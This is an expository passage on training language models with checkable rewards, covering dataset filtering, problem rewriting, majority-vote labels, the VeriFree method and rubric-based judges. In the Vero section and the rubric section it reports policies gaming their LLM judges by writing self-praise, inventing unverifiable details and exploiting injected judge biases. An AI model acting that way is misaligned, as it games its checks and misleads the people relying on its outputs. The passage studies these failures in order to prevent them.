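Developers can avoid most of the weaknesses of LLM judges by training only on problems that a program can check, but the training set then covers a narrower range of subjects, question forms and difficulties. It loses proofs and explanations, and strict filters also remove many problems that have definite answers.

### What the filters remove

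In *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) filtered public collections of mathematics problems to build a dataset for reinforcement learning. They wanted each problem to have a single verifiable answer that a model could write as a number or formula but not easily guess. They kept 204,112 of the original 643,374 problems, or 32%. The table shows how many problems matched each of the main filters.

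| Kind of problem | Problems matched | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 117,018 | 18% |
| Several parts | 87,984 | 14% |
| Proof | 40,509 | 6% |
| Similar in meaning to another problem | 27,952 | 4% |
| Yes or no | 5,375 | 0.8% |
| True or false | 949 | 0.1% |

In total, 233,907 problems match at least one filter, and some match several. Others were removed for different reasons, such as a solution that did not have exactly one boxed answer.

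Most of the problems in the table have an answer that a program could compare, and only the proofs have no answer at all. Multiple-choice questions are especially easy to check, but a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and the reward then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. Albalak and colleagues left out questions with several parts because it is unclear how to reward a partly correct response.

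The filters also removed problems that met the requirements. To find questions with several parts, Albalak and colleagues used both a language model and a simple search for patterns such as "(1) … (2)", and dropped anything that either one flagged. In Orca-Math, a set of machine-written word problems, this removed 18,375 problems. The search flagged 14,000 more problems than the language model did, so the language model had not flagged at least 14,000 of those removed. Albalak and colleagues describe their filters as deliberately stricter than necessary.

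Filtering also made the dataset easier. It kept 54% of the problems from Orca-Math, a grade-school source, and 22% of those from the largest olympiad source. As a result, Orca-Math's share rose from 24% of the collection to 33% of the final dataset, and the olympiad source's share fell from 23% to 17%, even after the researchers rewrote some of the multiple-choice questions and put them back.

Another filter dropped problems from most sources if neither of two Llama models ever produced the reference answer. The smaller model tried each problem 64 times and the larger one 5 to 8 times, generating about 31 million solutions in total. This removes many problems with misprinted answers, but also problems with correct answers that were too hard for those models. A misprint can survive if it matches a common mistake.

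Filters for other subjects remove different things. In *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the researchers built a dataset of 600,000 questions about images, including charts, diagrams, photographs and screenshots. They started with more than 250 existing datasets, kept 59, and then removed questions whose answers their programs could not reliably compare. The rejected answers included "AC = 4, BD = 4", "Isosceles triangle", "b = a cos C", the complex number 2 + 3i and "1.70 million", all of which a person could easily mark.

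Removing such questions had mixed effects on the trained model. Compared with no filtering, removing questions with unsuitable answers raised the general knowledge and recognition score by 2.1 points and barely changed the chart and science scores. A separate filter for vague or unanswerable questions raised the spatial score by 1.9 points but lowered the science and mathematics score by 1.8. Sarch and colleagues kept both filters because they judged that the largest gains outweighed the losses.

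### Rewriting problems so that a program can check them

Developers can often rewrite a problem instead of dropping it. Albalak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B turn multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and check its own rewrites. Of the 117,018 questions, 88,983 had a rewrite that passed. They then removed rewrites that neither this model nor a smaller Llama model could solve, and those that the smaller model always solved. After the remaining filters, 47,010 were left, about 40% of the original total.

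Some multiple-choice questions no longer have a single correct answer when the options are removed. For example, "Which of these numbers is prime: 91, 97, 119 or 133?" has one correct answer, but without the options, any of infinitely many primes would be correct.

Another common conversion gives every problem a whole-number answer. *SBSC* (2025), a paper on solving olympiad problems by writing code, did this for its test problems by having GPT-4o add a line to the question. One problem asks for the probability that an urn ends up with three balls of each colour, which is 1/5. An added line could ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator in lowest terms, which is 6. A checker then doesn't have to treat 1/5, 0.2 and 20% as the same answer.

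This conversion reduces false negatives but can create false positives. If the correct probability were 2/5, the sum of the numerator and denominator would be 7, and a model that wrongly found 1/6 or 3/4 would also answer 7. The conversion also adds a step in which a model can make a mistake after solving the problem correctly.

Turning proofs into questions with answers changes the task much more. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale with problems from an online mathematics forum. They removed only about 30,000 of 580,000 problems for being multiple-choice, yes-or-no or invalid, and used a language model to convert the proof problems into questions that require similar techniques. After they removed problems that resembled benchmark questions, 540,000 were left, 260,000 of them converted proofs.

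Suppose the original problem is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. A converted version could ask for the largest number that always divides n³ − n. A model can try n = 2 and n = 3, which give 6 and 24, and guess that the answer is 6. The new question covers the same mathematics, but a model can answer it without the proof that the original problem required.

The converted questions also had no reference answers, and neither did another 90,000 problems whose answers the researchers could not extract from the forum. For these 350,000 problems, Moshkov and colleagues treated the most common answer among the models' own solutions as correct. They kept far more of their problems than Albalak and colleagues did, but 65% of the problems in their dataset have no independent answer.

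Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the most common answer was wrong for 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. The strong models that Moshkov and colleagues used would probably do better, but many of their forum problems are hard.

A wrong majority answer does more damage to a filtered dataset than to a set of rewards. Suppose a model gets a problem wrong eight times, and three of its solutions share the most common answer. Rewards based on that answer are wrong for those three solutions but right for the other five, whereas a filter keeps only the three. In one reinforcement learning experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Developers who filter fine-tuning data cannot count on correctly rejected solutions to offset wrong majority answers in this way.

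Even so, an intermediate version of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset won a competition, solving 34 of 50 unpublished problems. This result does not show how much the 350,000 problems without reference answers contributed.

### Which tasks get a program and which get a judge

Developers can also check answers with programs where those work and use a judge for the rest. DeepSeek did this when it trained DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The first round of reinforcement learning used rule-based rewards on mathematics, code and similar problems, because the company worried that the model would exploit a learned reward model. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate solutions for fine-tuning, and added problems that rules could not check. For some of these, another DeepSeek model compared the response with the reference answer. The fine-tuning set had about 600,000 reasoning examples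 and 200,000 others, such as writing and factual questions.

Using an LLM judge at the fine-tuning stage is safer than using it for rewards. The judge can still accept wrong solutions, but the model writing them isn't being trained on the judge's verdicts, so training doesn't push that model toward text that fools the judge.

Sarch and colleagues used one LLM judge for rewards in reinforcement learning, but only where they had no suitable program. They also wrote nine rule-based reward functions, which, for example, compare numbers or short texts, check whether a click lands on the right part of a screen, or measure how well a predicted box overlaps the correct one. The judge scores captions and answers to open-ended questions, and contributes to the reward for about 83,000 of the 600,000 examples (14%).

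Writing more kinds of checkers can recover some of the lost coverage without a judge. When Sarch and colleagues used Math-Verify for every task, the trained model scored 51.0 on locating and counting objects, compared with 55.0 when each task had its own reward. On captions and instruction following, it scored 34.3 with Math-Verify and 70.6 with task-specific rewards. Scores on charts, science and spatial tasks differed by less than a point. A developer should therefore check whether a slightly more flexible program would work before dropping a task or giving it to a judge.

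### More sources, more answers or more subjects

Discarding uncheckable problems matters only if training on them would have made the model better. Experiments on data diversity seem to have conflicting results on this, mainly because they vary different things.

Guha and colleagues tested whether drawing questions from more sources helps. They ranked sources of code questions by how well a model did when trained on each one alone. They then built training sets of 31,600 questions each from the best source, the best two, and so on up to the best sixteen.

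| Code sources | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 |
| 2 | 41.3 |
| 4 | 38.6 |
| 8 | 37.0 |
| 16 | 36.4 |

Two sources did better than one, but adding more made the model worse. The researchers found similar results for mathematics and science, and they conclude that quality matters more than diversity. However, they added sources from best to worst, so the sets with more sources also contained more questions from weak ones. The experiment shows that variety does not make up for poor questions. Testing whether variety helps when quality stays the same would require comparing mixtures of equally good sources.

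The number of different questions within a subject also mattered little. Training on 16 answers to each science question gave an average score of 35.7, and training on one answer to each gave 35.5. Both training sets had the same total number of examples, so the first had only about 2,000 questions and the second had up to 31,600. At this scale, a developer could lose most of the questions in a subject without much harm, as long as the remaining ones were equally good and the teacher answered each several times.

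Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found in *OpenMMReasoner* that training on more solutions per question helps. They trained a model to answer questions about images, using up to eight verified solutions for each question. Going from one solution to eight raised the average score on three benchmarks from 50.5 to 55.2. It also made the training set much larger, so the gain may come from the amount of data as well as its variety.

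The same researchers then tried removing some of the solutions. A filter for very short solutions lowered the score from 55.2 to 54.2, and a filter based on difficulty lowered it to 51.3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drops to a loss of diversity, though the filters also left less data. Every solution had already passed a check of its final answer, so this result is evidence against discarding correct solutions for other reasons, not against removing wrong ones.

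The effect of dropping a whole subject depends on which subject it is. Guha and colleagues trained models on questions from one subject at a time and tested them on all three subjects. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher.

| Training questions | Code benchmarks | Mathematics benchmarks | Science benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
| Mathematics | 14.9 | 64.8 | 46.7 |
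| Science | 9.0 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

Training on science questions raised scores on the science benchmarks by only about three points more than training on mathematics or code did. Leaving out code reduced scores by much more. All these benchmarks have answer keys or tests, so they cannot measure performance on tasks that have neither.

### When every training task has a short answer

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Vero. Sarch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on 500,000 examples from the five categories with short, checkable answers, leaving out captions and instruction following. The model's average score on three benchmarks for open-ended conversation fell from 64.8 to 26.8, because it had learned to give short answers to everything.

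Better prompt instructions and a different answer format brought the score back to 47.7, so more than half of the loss came from how the researchers had asked for answers. To recover the rest, they had to add captions, open-ended questions and instruction-following tasks to the training. The score then reached 70.6, higher than before training, and the model kept its gains on the other tasks.

Some of this gain could reflect the judge's preferences, since benchmarks that needed a judge used the training judge or a related Qwen model. But the model trained on the full dataset improved most on a benchmark of verifiable instructions, by 13.0 points, compared with 3.7 and 5.4 points on the other two.

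In early runs, the policy exploited the judge by adding sentences that praised the response as complete and by inventing details, such as a gap of exactly 15 pixels between two boxes on a screen. The judge had a reference answer but not the image, so it could not directly check such a measurement. Sarch and colleagues told the judge to give the lowest score to any response that evaluated itself and to mark down padding. They report that this stopped the exploitation.

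They also trained models on one category at a time, with 100,000 examples each. Training on any of the five categories other than captions and instruction following made the model worse at captions and instruction following, by 16 to 36 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 7 to 14 points for the newer Qwen3-VL. Training on a mixture of all six categories, with the same total number of examples, improved every category for both models.

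These results suggest that developers lose most when they drop a whole kind of task. Removing a third of the algebra problems from a large dataset may do little harm, but a model that only has to write short answers in training can lose the ability to write anything else. Both Vero models are small, and a larger one might lose less.

### Generating problems with known answers

Developers can increase coverage and keep ground truth by constructing the answer before the problem. For example, a program can cut an image into pieces and shuffle them, and the problem is to restore the original order. The program has already recorded that order, so no person or other model has to solve the problem to supply the answer.

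Puzzles of this kind and questions based on games make up more than half of Vero's spatial category. Training on that category alone also raised scores in science and mathematics, by 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 6.6 for Qwen3-VL. The category also includes other material, so the puzzles may not account for the whole gain. The same training lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score on locating and counting objects by 4.3 points.

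Once a problem generator exists, each extra problem takes almost no effort to produce, and its label is wrong only if the generator has a bug. But a generator can produce only problems whose answers it can compute, so it would be of little use for legal arguments or medical advice.

Developers can get labels for a few of the existing problems that have no answers. Training a policy on its own majority answers instead tends to fail in long runs. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 updates while the measured reward kept rising. In another study, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented this kind of collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were picked at random.

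Formal proof can also provide rewards without ground-truth answers. In a third study in the survey, a system accepted a majority answer only after proving it in Lean. For three models, training with these rewards gave almost the same results as training with ground truth, for example an average of 35.40 compared with 35.56. The method requires problems that a program can translate into Lean, so it extends coverage within mathematics but not far beyond it.

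### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Many questions in subjects such as chemistry, law and economics have a reference answer that a rule-based checker handles badly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, propose a method called VeriFree that uses the reference answer but needs no checker or judge. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes a reasoning trace z for the question x and stops before giving its answer.
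2. The training program inserts the reference answer y* after the trace.
3. The program calculates how likely the policy was to write that answer itself. This probability is the reward:

R(z) = π(y* | x, z).

In the coin example, suppose that after a sound trace the policy has a 60% chance of writing "1/2", a 30% chance of writing "0.5" and a 10% chance of writing a wrong answer. If the reference answer is "1/2", the reward is 0.6. After a trace that treats the three results as equally likely, the chance of writing "1/2" might be only 5%, and the reward would be 0.05.

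If the policy wrote many answers after the sound trace and a program compared the text of each with the reference, the average reward would also be 0.6. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same objective when only one answer text is correct. VeriFree's estimate is less noisy because it uses the reference answer's probability directly, so it doesn't depend on which answer the policy writes.

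The update also makes the reference answer more likely after the trace, in proportion to the same probability. Two earlier methods gave this part of the update a fixed weight. If a trace ended with 7 apples and the correct answer was 6, those methods would still train the model to write 6 after it, which could teach the model to ignore its reasoning. VeriFree gives such a trace very little weight.

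The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that compares answers. The table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Before training | Trained with the verifier | Trained with VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
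| Qwen3-4B | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

VeriFree did about as well as the verifier, and slightly better on the largest model. That model improved in every subject, though more in physics (11.0 points) than in law (5.9) or psychology (3.8). In another experiment, the researchers removed all mathematics from the training data, and the model still improved on mathematics benchmarks.

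The method needs little computation. The policy processes each trace once more with the reference answer attached, which is much faster than generating text, and developers don't need to keep a second model in memory. In the earlier experiments with answer checkers, adding a small judge lengthened training by 6% to 26%.

VeriFree's main drawback is false negatives. It counts only the exact text of the reference, so a policy that prefers "0.5" gets too little reward when the reference writes the same value differently. When Zhou and colleagues added other correct forms of each answer, the results improved slightly. A related method averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens. Gupta and Joshi report that this score ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 69% for a model verifier and 61% for a rule-based one. It still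 gives too little credit to correct paraphrases.

Neither method solves the problem of long answers. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens, so their data covers more subjects but not more kinds of answer. An explanation can take so many forms that even an excellent policy would almost never write the reference word for word. Like an answer checker, VeriFree can't verify that a trace is sound.

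### Scoring long answers with rubrics

For questions that need a long answer, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria a good response should meet. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might include advising emergency care and asking about other symptoms. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward depends on how many it meets. Each decision is narrower than judging whether the whole response is good.

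Judges that grade answers against criteria can still be wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak judge accepted 10.3% of unmet criteria and rejected 6.8% of met ones on medical questions, compared with 19.8% and 4.4% on science questions. These rates measure agreement with a panel of leading models, which can itself be wrong. Taken at face value, they give a J (1 minus both error rates) of 0.83 for medicine and 0.76 for science, well above the 0.50 of the MATH-500 judge. But they apply to single criteria. Judges can also do worse on difficult criteria. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%.

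The errors can also grow during training. With the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. In a separate experiment, researchers gave judges eight biases, and policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 updates.

A reference answer helps here too, because whoever writes the rubric can base the criteria on it. Policies trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 32.0 for policies trained with rubrics written without them. This approach requires a good reference answer for every question, which may take an expert to write. Once the rubric exists, though, developers can use it to score any number of responses.

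A rubric can also leave out something important or ask for the wrong thing, and a more accurate judge doesn't correct that. When researchers reversed the criteria in one experiment, the policy's score fell from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did much less damage. When the medical study used a strong judge, wrongly credited criteria did not increase. Yet other judges who compared the responses without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answer for 78.4% of the questions. Those judges may also be wrong, and without an independent standard, the developers would need medical experts to settle the disagreement.
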